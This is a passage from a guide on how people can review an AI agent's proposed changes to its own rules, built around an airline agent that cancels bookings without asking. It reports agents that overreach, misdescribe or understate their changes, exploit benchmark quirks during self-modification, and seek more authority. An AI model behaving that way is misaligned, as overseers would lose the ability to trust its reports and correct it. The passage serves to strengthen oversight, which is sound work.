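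The third group consists of changes that a person can handle in batches. These should be narrow, easy to undo and of a kind that somebody has already examined. Meta runs a large system of this sort for computer code, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe. For changes written by AI, it works roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code under financial-reporting controls.
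2. For changes that an agent makes from prewritten instructions, the system checks the record of those instructions. They must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reversed or rejected the resulting changes. A daily limit applies to each set of instructions.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only the lower-risk changes continue.
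4. An AI reviewer reads the code and sends anything that looks risky to a person.
5. A change that passes waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

The whole system, which also handles some code written by people, has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed about a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents about a fiftieth as often. But the system selects low-risk changes, so both rates would probably be low even if the automatic review added nothing.

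At the airline, small corrections could take effect after a day's delay and appear in a weekly list, where the reviewer could undo any of them. The reviewer could also judge several copies of the same edit in a single decision, as could have been done with AllPath's four identical rules. The airline should not bundle unrelated edits, though, because a reviewer might approve a weak one along with the rest.

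Everything else should go to a person, one proposal at a time. This includes any change that can't be sorted with confidence, any change whose effects nobody could undo, however small it looks, and any change on which informed people could disagree, like the two that AllPath's operator rejected. It also matters who reviews the change. Some of the reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted security or permissions changes to go to the person responsible for that area.

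The table sorts six possible proposals from the airline's agent.

| Proposed change | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt airport name in a standard reply | Weekly list | Narrow, easy to undo and a familiar kind of edit |
| Replace "reimbursement" with "refund" in six skills | One decision for all six | The reviewer would otherwise answer the same question six times |
| Shorten a greeting that a colleague rewrote yesterday | Back to the agent | The proposal starts from text that no longer exists |
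| Confirm with the customer before any cancellation | Somebody who deals with cancellations | Affects 2,000 cancellations a month, and people may disagree about "any" |
| Issue refunds of up to $200 without a supervisor | Not through this channel | Gives the agent more authority |
| Count a cancellation as unwanted only if the customer complains | Not through this channel | Changes how the airline measures the agent's mistakes |

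If an AI model does some of the sorting, it should not read the agent's arguments for the change. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its checker sees, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The checker still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A model that sorts proposals could similarly mistake a supervisor's approval of one refund for approval of a refund rule.

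### The objection that fewer requests catch fewer faults

Any procedure for sorting proposals will sometimes let a bad one skip review, and the reviewer then can't catch its faults. Automatic checks would have let through both of the proposals that AllPath's operator rejected. A reviewer who reads every proposal may also notice that several harmless-looking edits add up to a large change.

The reply is that a request only gives the reviewer a chance to catch a fault if they actually examine it. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and a tired reviewer who sees all 100 catches two of the bad ones. With sorting, the reviewer sees only 30 proposals, including eight of the bad ones, while the other two take effect automatically. The reviewer now does better overall by catching three of the eight. In general, sorting catches more faults when

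(share of bad proposals that reach the reviewer) × (catch rate with the short queue) > (catch rate with the full queue).

In this example, the catch rate has to rise from 20% to more than 25%, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. So the argument depends on whether people judge better when they have less to review.

Reviewers may get worse at catching problems as they handle more requests. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session than late. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests, and found that sending this reviewer every request was less safe than sending a moderate share. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it shows why more review could be worse if they do.

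Sorting also makes bad proposals a larger share of what the reviewer sees, 27% instead of 10% in the example above. This may help the reviewer catch them, because people tend to miss rare things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so a reviewer with a sorted queue may also reject more good proposals. These results may not carry over to reviewers, since judging a proposed rule is quite different from recognising a cell.

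The most direct test gives the reply little support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the seven. A second group first set standing rules, which reduced their requests to an average of 10.9, but they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For a third group, an AI model cut the requests to 10, which included all seven overreaching actions. This group approved 46.1% of the seven, even though most of the requests they saw should have been refused.

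Yan's participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is too short to test fatigue. Setting the rules may also have made the second group feel safer than they were. But the result is a reason not to assume that a shorter queue improves judgement by itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives another. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. When they missed these defects, it was because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence, and they were often still highly confident.

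Sorting is therefore worth its risks only if the reviewer uses the saved time to examine the remaining proposals more closely. The airline should also have somebody read a random sample of the changes that took effect automatically, and require individual approval again for any kind of change in which the sample reveals faults. Even then, some bad changes will be in effect for a while before anyone notices. If the airline took eight days, the median delay at AllPath, to remove a bad cancellation rule, the agent would have handled about 530 cancellations under it by then.

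## Stating exactly what would change

A reviewer can't judge a change without knowing what it is, but people often approve changes to agents' instructions without commenting on them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests (requests to merge a set of changes into a software project) that changed instruction files for coding agents. In 72% of them, no reviewer, human or AI, evaluated the new instructions in a comment. In a third, reviewers commented on other parts of the request but not on the instructions. Some of these reviewers may have read the instructions and found nothing wrong. But 69% of the requests also changed other files, so reviewers had to divide their attention.

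### How to describe the change

The airline could put together a description of the proposed rule as follows:

1. Software shows the present text and the proposed text side by side, with enough surrounding lines to make sense of both.
2. The software names the version it compared, such as "cancellation instructions, version 14".
3. The agent lists every rule that the change edits, and any other rule on the same subject.
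4. The agent states when the new rule applies, with any exceptions, and where the rule will be stored.
5. The agent puts unrelated changes in separate proposals.

Seeing the old text helps the reviewer notice what would disappear, such as the expert knowledge that models deleted in Chen's experiments. But in 67% of the requests that Yang and colleagues studied, the author only added instructions, so there was no old text to show. The airline's rule is also an addition, so the left-hand column should show whatever governs cancellations now, which might be the line "When a customer asks to cancel, cancel the booking and explain the refund". If no rule covers the case, the column should show that the model decides for itself.

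The version number shows whether the comparison is out of date and lets people check later exactly what the reviewer approved. AllPath's software avoids outdated comparisons by recomputing its diff.

The list of related rules can expose contradictions that a diff of the cancellation instructions wouldn't show, such as the one with the airline's refund skill. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends checking every file that describes the same practice. Software can list the files a change edits, but finding unchanged rules on the same subject requires searching by meaning, which may miss some.

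An agent may also follow a new rule where it isn't needed. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with versions of real skills from before and after people added a rule. On requests that needed the rule, 16 open models followed it 41 percentage points more often on average with the new version. But on requests that didn't need it, the six models tested also used the command or file path it named 2 to 6 points more often. Stating clearly when the rule applies at least lets the reviewer recognise such cases as mistakes.

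Where the rule is stored affects how often the agent follows it. Many agents read a skill in full only when they decide they need it. In tasks that four agents carried out with tools, a new rule helped about half as much when the skill was read this way as when it was always in view. These rules named commands or file paths, so the figures may differ for a rule about talking to customers. But the reviewer should know whether the airline's agent will see the confirmation rule in every conversation or only after it opens the cancellation skill.

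Agents also tend to combine changes. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that 39.9% of a sample of pull requests from Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of similar requests from people. Many of them combined a code change with tests for it, which isn't a fault. But combining unrelated changes makes it easier to miss a defect, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

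Two changes should usually go in separate proposals if the reviewer could sensibly approve one and reject the other. The airline's agent should therefore propose a shorter greeting separately from the confirmation rule. It should propose the confirmation rule and the matching edit to the refund skill together, because approving only one would leave the agent with conflicting instructions.

### Why the comparison should come from software

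The agent could write out the old and new text itself, but models don't always copy text faithfully. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make a complex edit to a document and then reverse it, which should restore the original. After 20 such steps, even the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Adding one rule is much easier than these edits, and newer models may do better. But *WordInferBench* (2026) found that agents given a specific target in a Word document sometimes changed other parts of it.

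If the airline's agent accidentally drops a line about unaccompanied children while adding its rule, a diff made by ordinary software will show the missing line. The agent's own description of the change probably won't, because the agent doesn't know it dropped anything.

The reviewer still needs a summary in plain language, especially if the diff is long. It should describe the overall result, not each step the agent took. Software can check that the summary mentions every file in the diff, and a separate model can check whether the summary matches the diff in meaning.

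*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could judge whether a description of a code change matched its diff. The test used accurate descriptions and versions of them with errors added. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20B, caught 96% of the descriptions that claimed a change missing from the diff and 81% of those that left out an important change. Its overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 11% of the accurate descriptions. The errors were artificial, so the model might do better or worse on an agent's real mistakes.

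The same model caught only 52% of the descriptions that gave a wrong purpose. One of these descriptions claimed that deleting a line would improve monitoring, when the programmer had deleted it to fix a bug. The diff didn't contain the real reason, so the false one looked plausible. A summary can also describe a change accurately but in persuasive wording, and comparing it with the diff won't reveal that.

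This check should not replace the reviewer. When Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents changes to instruction files that people had already reviewed, the agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns. The agents almost never questioned whether a rule should exist.

### How often agents misdescribe their changes

Most of the evidence comes from code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored how well each description matched the change:

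score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. Gong and colleagues classed a score below 0.61 as a high mismatch, and found high mismatches in 406 requests, or 1.7%.

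This detector is weak. When two of the researchers tested it on 600 requests they had labelled by hand, about 74% of the requests it flagged were real mismatches, and it found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. The formula also doesn't check whether the description and the change mean the same thing. If the airline's agent described its rule as "confirm before cancellations with a fee" when the new text covered all cancellations, the formula probably wouldn't flag it. So 1.7% is a poor guide to how often agents misdescribe changes to their rules.

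The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0% it understated the scope of the change, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or incomplete. Understated scope is probably the most dangerous for a self-modification proposal, because an undisclosed change takes effect without anybody having considered it. If a promised rule is missing, the old fault continues and someone may notice.

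People misdescribe their changes too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs about as well as people's did, or slightly better. The study only looked at pull requests that projects had accepted, so the worst descriptions may not have been in the sample. Its similarity measures were also too coarse to catch a missing exception.

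Projects accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch requests that Gong and colleagues found, compared with 80.0% of the others. This is only an association, and reviewers may have rejected the changes for reasons other than their descriptions. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 high-mismatch requests, and projects accepted just 3.4% of those 234. Some were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Projects would not accept an empty change even if it had a good description. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, task type and size of the change, but they could not adjust for the quality of the work.

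A pull request may be accepted without any human judging it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the agents' pull requests in the same collection had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI.

The same problem affects *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which linked more structured descriptions with faster responses and completion. Of the five agents compared, only OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists often. Half of the completed Codex requests took about a minute or less from start to finish, which is hardly long enough for a careful review. Codex also made smaller changes than some of the other agents, and the researchers acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the difference in speed.

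The study therefore can't show that structure makes review faster, and it didn't measure whether reviewers made better decisions. A neat layout might help someone approve a bad change more quickly. It still makes sense to use the same layout for every proposal, because the reviewer will know where to look and will notice a missing part, but these studies don't test those benefits.

### What a diff of a rule hides

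Even a perfect diff shows only which words changed, and a small edit can affect many cases. If the airline's agent replaced "cancellation" with "change" in its rule, the diff would show one altered word, but the agent would then also have to ask before moving a passenger to another seat or adding a meal.

An edit can also have effects that aren't apparent from its wording. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words or less and the text between its actions to 25. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problems, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and said that it had hurt coding quality when combined with other changes to the instructions. A reviewer who saw only the diff would probably have thought the change affected only length.

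Conversely, a long diff may look like a substantial improvement and have no effect on the cases that matter. In an experiment in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a model's instructions, and the researchers compared its answers to 20 test questions before and after. Four participants' rewrites changed none of the outcomes.

A diff also doesn't show how an agent will interpret an ambiguous rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents whose policy didn't specify whether they could suggest cancelling and rebooking when a direct change was forbidden. The test treated this suggestion as wrong in one task and acceptable in another. One extra sentence in the policy would have resolved the ambiguity for every task. In a similar test with shops' policies, *DRIP-R* (2026), agents scored 0.26 higher on following policy when they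 received a definite rule for each ambiguous case.

### Showing the behaviour before and after

A short table of what the agent would do in particular situations makes these differences easier for the reviewer to see. Suppose the airline is choosing between "confirm with the customer before any cancellation" and "confirm with the customer before any cancellation with a fee". The rules look similar and both seem reasonable. Suppose also that, of the 2,000 cancellations a month, 700 carry a fee and 40 happen when the passenger has only asked a question.

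| Situation | Cancellations a month | Present rules | "Any cancellation" | "Any cancellation with a fee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger only asks a question, fee applies | 25 | Cancels without asking | Asks first | Asks first |
| Passenger only asks a question, no fee | 15 | Cancels without asking | Asks first | Cancels without asking |
| Passenger clearly asks to cancel, fee applies | 675 | Cancels without asking | Asks first | Asks first |
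| Passenger clearly asks to cancel, no fee | 1,285 | Cancels without asking | Asks first | Cancels without asking |

If the agent follows the rules perfectly, the broader rule prevents 15 more unwanted cancellations a month than the narrower one, but it also makes the agent ask 1,285 more questions of passengers who have already made themselves clear. The reviewer can now decide whether that is worthwhile. It may well be, because a passenger who loses a booking by mistake might have to pay much more for the same seat, even if the cancellation was free.

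The table may also suggest a third rule, which is to confirm only when the passenger hasn't clearly asked to cancel. This would avoid nearly all the unnecessary questions. But the rule depends on the agent telling a question from an instruction, which may be what the agent gets wrong.

The entries should come from running the agent under both sets of rules, because an agent doesn't always follow its instructions. "Asked first in 18 of 20 runs" is more informative than "asks first". *Testora* (2025) describes a similar method for code. The tool runs the old and new versions of the code on the same tests, and a model then checks whether each difference in behaviour fits the stated purpose of the change. If the airline's agent started asking for confirmation before quoting a refund, this method could flag the difference as unintended.

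To choose the situations, the airline can take each important word in the rule and find one case it covers and one it doesn't. For "cancellation", one passenger could cancel a whole trip and another could drop only the return flight. The agent can suggest cases but shouldn't make the final choice, since it could leave out the ones where its rule does badly. Somebody at the airline should add a few cases picked at random from recent conversations.

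## Giving evidence that the change is needed and works

The airline's agent proposes its rule because it sometimes cancels bookings without asking. This reason depends on three claims: the fault occurs often enough to matter, something in the current rules causes it, and the new rule would fix it. Any of them could be false while the other two look plausible, so the proposal should support each one separately.

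| Claim | What to attach | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs | Records of failures, with their frequency | The number of unwanted cancellations in a random sample |
| A particular rule causes it | The same tasks with that rule removed | Conversations run without the line that tells the agent to cancel |
| The new rule repairs it | Results on *held-out tasks*, which nobody used to find or write the change | Fresh conversations run under the old and new rules |

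### How often the fault occurs

A single bad conversation shows only that the fault is possible. Suppose someone at the airline reads 200 cancellations picked at random and finds four that the passenger hadn't asked for. That is 2%, or 40 a month, but with a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 100 a month. Even 10 lost bookings may justify an extra question, and if so, the reviewer doesn't need a better estimate. A count of complaints would probably be too low, because some passengers won't complain.

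Some failures are also partly bad luck, because an agent can handle the same request differently each time. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that served simulated airline and retail customers and wrote rules for itself. When they simply reran tasks chosen because the model had failed them, its success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. On tasks it had always solved, the rate fell from 100% to 92.9%.

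If the airline's agent collects its worst conversations, adds its rule and reruns them, some will therefore improve even if the rule does nothing. The airline should rerun them with the old version too. In the study, comparing new runs with the original records would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions about whether to keep a group of edits.

### What causes the fault

If the agent blames the line "When a customer asks to cancel, cancel the booking and explain the refund", the airline can run 50 test conversations with and without it. In each one, the passenger asks about cancelling but doesn't ask to cancel. If removing the line reduces unwanted cancellations from 20 to 4, the line is probably a cause. If they fall only to 19, it's more likely that the agent misreads questions. The test might also suggest a better change, since rewriting the line could prevent most of the harm without making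 the agent question passengers who clearly want to cancel.

An agent can fail even when its instructions are clear. When Zhang and colleagues' model diagnosed its failed conversations, it attributed 56% of them to guidance that was missing, unclear or in a document it hadn't opened, and the other 44% to not following clear guidance it had read. These are the model's own diagnoses, so the shares may be wrong. The distinction is still useful, because if the airline's agent already ignores an instruction to confirm, adding a second one may not help much.

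*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines how well agents use a failure to repair themselves. It begins with public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise agent code. For most changes, a model read the record of one failed task and suggested a general improvement, which a coding agent then made. The system picked the failed task at random, so the study could compare how often a change repaired that task with how often it repaired the agent's other failures.

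Of 145 changes, 12 (8.3%) repaired the task that had prompted them. The repair rate for other failures was 11.6%, and the gap could easily be chance, so the changes showed no sign of being better at repairing the failures that prompted them. They could still have been useful, because a change that helps every task equally would give the same result. However, on the benchmark SWE-bench, a typical change repaired about seven tasks and broke about six, out of 58.

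In He's first controlled experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following short written instructions. The model then saw one of its failures, with the correct answer, and revised the instructions. Some revisions started from sound instructions, and others from instructions with bad rules planted in them, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten.

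| | Sound instructions | Planted bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that repaired the question shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate for the other failed questions | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Average change in score, in percentage points | −19.0 | +5.4 |
| Revisions that raised the score | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

The model was clearly better at repairing the question it had seen. But when the original instructions were sound, the average revision broke far more answers than it fixed, repairing 28% of 37 failures and breaking 31% of 143 correct answers. Many of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten a line about length and format. More lenient marking and more room to answer recovered about half of the loss.

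The planted rules also show that a model can name a cause without repairing it. One rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". The model's diagnosis mentioned this rule in 7 of 12 such cases, but six of those seven diagnoses attributed the error to breaking the rule, when the model had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions stopped the rule from causing failures, and two made the rule firmer.

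The model did better with the rounding rule. In five of six cases, it decided it had rounded when it shouldn't have, limited the rule accordingly and repaired the question. There were only 18 cases in all, one person or system coded each diagnosis, and the model is small. But a reviewer who saw the right rule in a diagnosis could easily have assumed that the revision dealt with it. The airline's agent might similarly point to the right line and then propose to "follow the cancellation instruction more carefully".

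### Whether the new rule repairs it

A rule that fixes the conversation behind it may spoil others that used to go well. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built software that tests for this before an agent's new rule becomes permanent. When it can replay old sessions, it works as follows:

1. The agent writes a rule after a failure.
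2. The software replays up to three similar failures with the rule in force, and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with some scores that were good before.
3. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and used its tools correctly.
4. It accepts the rule if the score that prompted it rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case, and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

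The software rejected 383 rules based on replays. Of these, 211 (55%) improved the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. Testing only the original failure would have led to all 211 being accepted.

Some of these rules may have been harmless, though, because the software compares a new run with the old score, and Zhang and colleagues' reruns suggest that some previously good sessions will score lower by chance. The software also misses damage outside the two protected cases. Where replay was impossible, it checked the next three sessions instead, without any protected cases. It always had to do this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and it rejected nothing there.

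The airline can apply the same principle to more cases. It should rerun both versions several times on conversations that went wrong and on a larger number that went well, such as those where passengers clearly asked to cancel.

Held-out tasks are also necessary, because a rule can fit too closely to the examples that inspired it. Some systems accept rules on weaker evidence. In *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a group of models learns rules for marking private information in documents. The system accepts a new rule if the score improves on the same eight documents that revealed the errors, and only later checks the whole set of rules on 16 others.

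Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined how much of such gains is real. They let three automatic methods revise agents' instructions, skills and code. The agents improved significantly on the tasks used for the search in 21 of 25 settings, but on average 54% of that gain came from exploiting quirks of the benchmark and another 14% from using more computation. One benchmark's quirks also carried over to the held-out tasks. In the 15 settings that excluded it, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on the search tasks in 13, and the revised agent did worse than the original in four.

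Even held-out tasks can mislead if they share a quirk with the tasks used for the search. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, one option often stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this option appeared in the search questions, it was the right answer, and all three methods learned to choose it. On the held-out questions, one revised agent correctly answered all 53 that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

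Ding and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by removing the suspected one from the revised agent and measuring how far its score fell. They also gave the original agent as much computation as the revised one, to see whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. If the airline's test passengers all begin with "How much would it cost to...", the agent may have learned to recognise the phrase, so some held-out conversations should come from another month or from passengers who write differently.

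Real repairs carry over to new tasks when many failures share a cause. In He's second study, which had a held-out test and a plan written in advance, Qwen3-4B gained 2.2 to 4.4 points on average from revising instructions that contained a planted faulty rule, but nothing from revising sound instructions. A tool-using agent with faulty helper code gained more. Even without planted bugs, the agent's score rose by 9.8 points when the researcher directed the edit to the right part, because the original agent kept making the same few mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents.

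The study recommends recording three results for every revision: whether it fixed the failure that prompted it, how many of the agent's other failures it fixed, and how many correct answers it broke. A reviewer who sees only the overall score can't distinguish a rule that fixes 20 tasks and breaks 4 from one that fixes 60 and breaks 44.

### How reliable the verifier is

With hundreds of test conversations to score, the airline will probably use a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether the agent did a task correctly. The reviewer then relies on the verifier as well as the agent, so the proposal should include evidence that the verifier is accurate. To get it, the airline has to compare the verifier's scores with a reference it trusts, such as a careful human reader's scores or the final state of the booking database.

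Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, whose own example is also an airline agent that cancels without asking, measure a verifier's strength by its Matthews correlation with the reference:

strength = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

Here *a* is the number of conversations that both the verifier and the reference pass, *b* the number that only the verifier passes, *c* the number that only the reference passes, and *d* the number that both fail. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict counts as 0. Such a verifier can still have high accuracy. If 98% of the airline's cancellations are proper, a verifier that passes everything is right 98% of the time but has a strength of 0.

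Wang and Qi tested a judge (a language model used as a verifier) on 80 conversations with simulated airline customers. The judge and the reference both passed 30 conversations and both failed 38. The judge wrongly passed 4 and wrongly failed 8. Its accuracy was 85% and its strength was 0.70. But all four wrong passes came from one task and the eight wrong failures came from two, so the true strength could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

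Two verifiers of similar strength can differ in which mistakes they make more often. This judge passed 10% of the bad conversations and failed 21% of the good ones. A program that checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions was about as strong, at 0.67, but it passed 21% of the bad conversations and failed 12% of the good ones. Wrong passes are more dangerous here because they can make a bad rule look good. To show that its verifier passes at most 5% of bad conversations, the airline needs about 59 separate tasks on which the agent failed, and the verifier has to catch every failure.

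If the judge errs equally often under both versions of the rules, the measured gain shrinks, and a true improvement of 8 points would appear as about 5.5. The problem is worse if the new rule changes how the judge errs. A judge might regard "Shall I go ahead and cancel?" as good service and overlook an error later in the conversation, so the new rule would seem to help even if outcomes were no better. A judge can also wrongly penalize the new version. While Tayebati and colleagues were developing their system, 14% of the judge's sampled explanations faulted the agent for using the new system's own harmless tools. Clearer instructions to the judge reduced this to 0.17%. The airline should therefore check its verifier on conversations from both versions.

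A verifier can also fail completely without producing an error message. Wang and Qi's company used a judge to score sets of training examples for diversity. The judge was supposed to lower the score when most of the examples came from one task. In the configuration the company was using, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. It gave the same score at every level of imbalance in 9 of the 37 configurations they tried. All nine used the smallest of three models, and on identical inputs both larger models responded to the imbalance. Two cheap tests can reveal such a failure:

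- **Delete the signal.** Remove the property that the verifier should judge and see whether the score changes. The airline could delete the passenger's "yes, please cancel" from a conversation. A verifier that checks for consent should now fail it.
- **Check the guarantees.** For each technical setting that the verifier relies on, such as a required answer format, send an input that would get a different answer if the setting were ignored. Three of the settings that Wang and Qi relied on had not taken effect.

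They also fixed the problem by telling the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge complied in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it never scored that low on the same inputs. A precise instruction such as "fail the conversation if the agent cancels before the passenger agrees" may similarly work better than "check that the agent behaves considerately".

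Wang and Qi tested whether a weaker verifier chooses worse instructions for an agent, but their results didn't settle the question. They weakened a reliable verifier by reversing more and more of its verdicts at random, and let it choose among eight versions of the instructions. When its strength was near 0, it chose versions that scored 6.7 points lower on held-out tasks than those chosen with the correct verdicts. The trend could have been chance, because there were only 20 held-out tasks and they estimate that about 220 would be needed. The eight versions were also too similar for a bad choice to matter much, and a second test with retail customers showed no trend. The experiment is therefore a weak reason either to trust or to dismiss a proposal because of its verifier's strength.

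### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the agent succeeds on 54% of held-out tasks under the present rules and 62% under the new ones, with 200 separate tasks for each version. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of tasks per version. This gives 8 ± 9.6 points, or about −1.6 to 17.6. The new rule may well be a large improvement, but the result is also compatible with a small loss. With 800 tasks per version and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3.2 to 12.8 points, which would be good evidence of an improvement.

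In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty when comparing models. But the formula is an approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such approximations are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks, so even 200 is near the limit.

The airline can estimate the gain more precisely from its 200 tasks by pairing, which means running both versions on each task. Some tasks are hard under any rules, and pairing removes that source of variation. Suppose 33 tasks go from failure to success and 17 go the other way. The gain is still 8 points, but the interval narrows to about 1.2 to 14.8. If 58 tasks improved and 42 got worse, the gain would again be 8 points, but pairing would hardly narrow the interval, because the two versions would succeed on largely unrelated sets of tasks.

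*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing typically reduced the number of tasks needed by a factor of 2.15. It may help slightly less with conversations, where Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 to 0.55 between the outcomes under two versions. Using the same random seed for both didn't help, even when the simulated customer began both conversations with the same words. At a correlation of 0.5, the airline would need about 300 shared tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points. Without pairing, it would need almost 600 for each version.

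Small tests can miss real improvements. Even if a change makes no task worse, it must improve at least six tasks for the result to be significant in a standard exact test. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a 60-task test has only about an 8% chance of detecting a change that repairs 5% of tasks on average. "No significant difference" in such a test is therefore almost no evidence that the change doesn't work or that it does no harm.

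*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two sources of noise: variation in a model's answers to the same question, and chance in which questions are in the test. Running each task several times reduces only the first, so it is not equivalent to adding tasks. If chance explained all the changed outcomes in the airline's paired test, four runs per task would narrow the interval to about 4.6 to 11.4 points, but if the same tasks changed every time, the extra runs would not narrow it at all.

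| Test | 95% interval for a gain of 8 points |
|---|---|
| 200 separate tasks per version | −1.6 to 17.6 |
| 800 separate tasks per version | 3.2 to 12.8 |
| 200 shared tasks, one run each | 1.2 to 14.8 |
| 200 shared tasks, four runs each | Between 1.2 to 14.8 and 4.6 to 11.4 |

In Wang and Qi's experiments, repeated runs of the same task usually gave the same result, so adding tasks was much more useful than adding runs. If a change was tested on 200 tasks with four runs each, the proposal should report the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, and not count them as 800 separate tasks.

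The airline can also test the rule where it should matter most, in conversations where passengers only ask a question. If unwanted cancellations fell from 20 in 50 of these conversations to 3 in 50, the improvement would be 34 percentage points. Even a test this small would put the improvement between about 19 and 49 points, if the two versions used separate conversations. The airline would still need to test ordinary conversations to find out whether the rule does damage elsewhere.

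These calculations assume that the agent tested only one rule. If it tested 20 useless rules independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one seemed significantly better than the current rules. With 200 separate tasks per version, the best of the 20 would appear to gain about 9 points on average, more than the 8 points in the example. A reviewer who saw only the winning rule and its score couldn't tell that the agent had tried 19 others.

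The proposal should therefore state how many rules the agent tried, including rewordings. The airline could demand stronger evidence for each rule, but for 20 candidates this would require nearly twice as many tasks. A simpler solution is to choose the best rule on one set of tasks and then test only that rule on another. *HarnessBank* (2026) does this, scoring the winner once on a set of tasks that the agent never sees during the search. If the airline's agent fails such a test and rewords its rule, the airline needs a new set of tasks for the next test, because the old ones are no longer held out.

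## Giving counterexamples and the case against the change

A rule can improve the agent's average result and still consistently harm one kind of passenger. When 33 test conversations improve and 17 get worse, some of the 17 are probably bad luck. But if ten of them involve a refund deadline, the rule has a flaw, and a bigger test would only measure the average more precisely. A *counterexample* is a case in which the proposed rule gives a worse result than the present one. The proposal should describe the counterexamples the agent found and how thoroughly it searched, since an agent that tried only ten easy cases can truthfully report that it found no problems.

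### How to search for counterexamples

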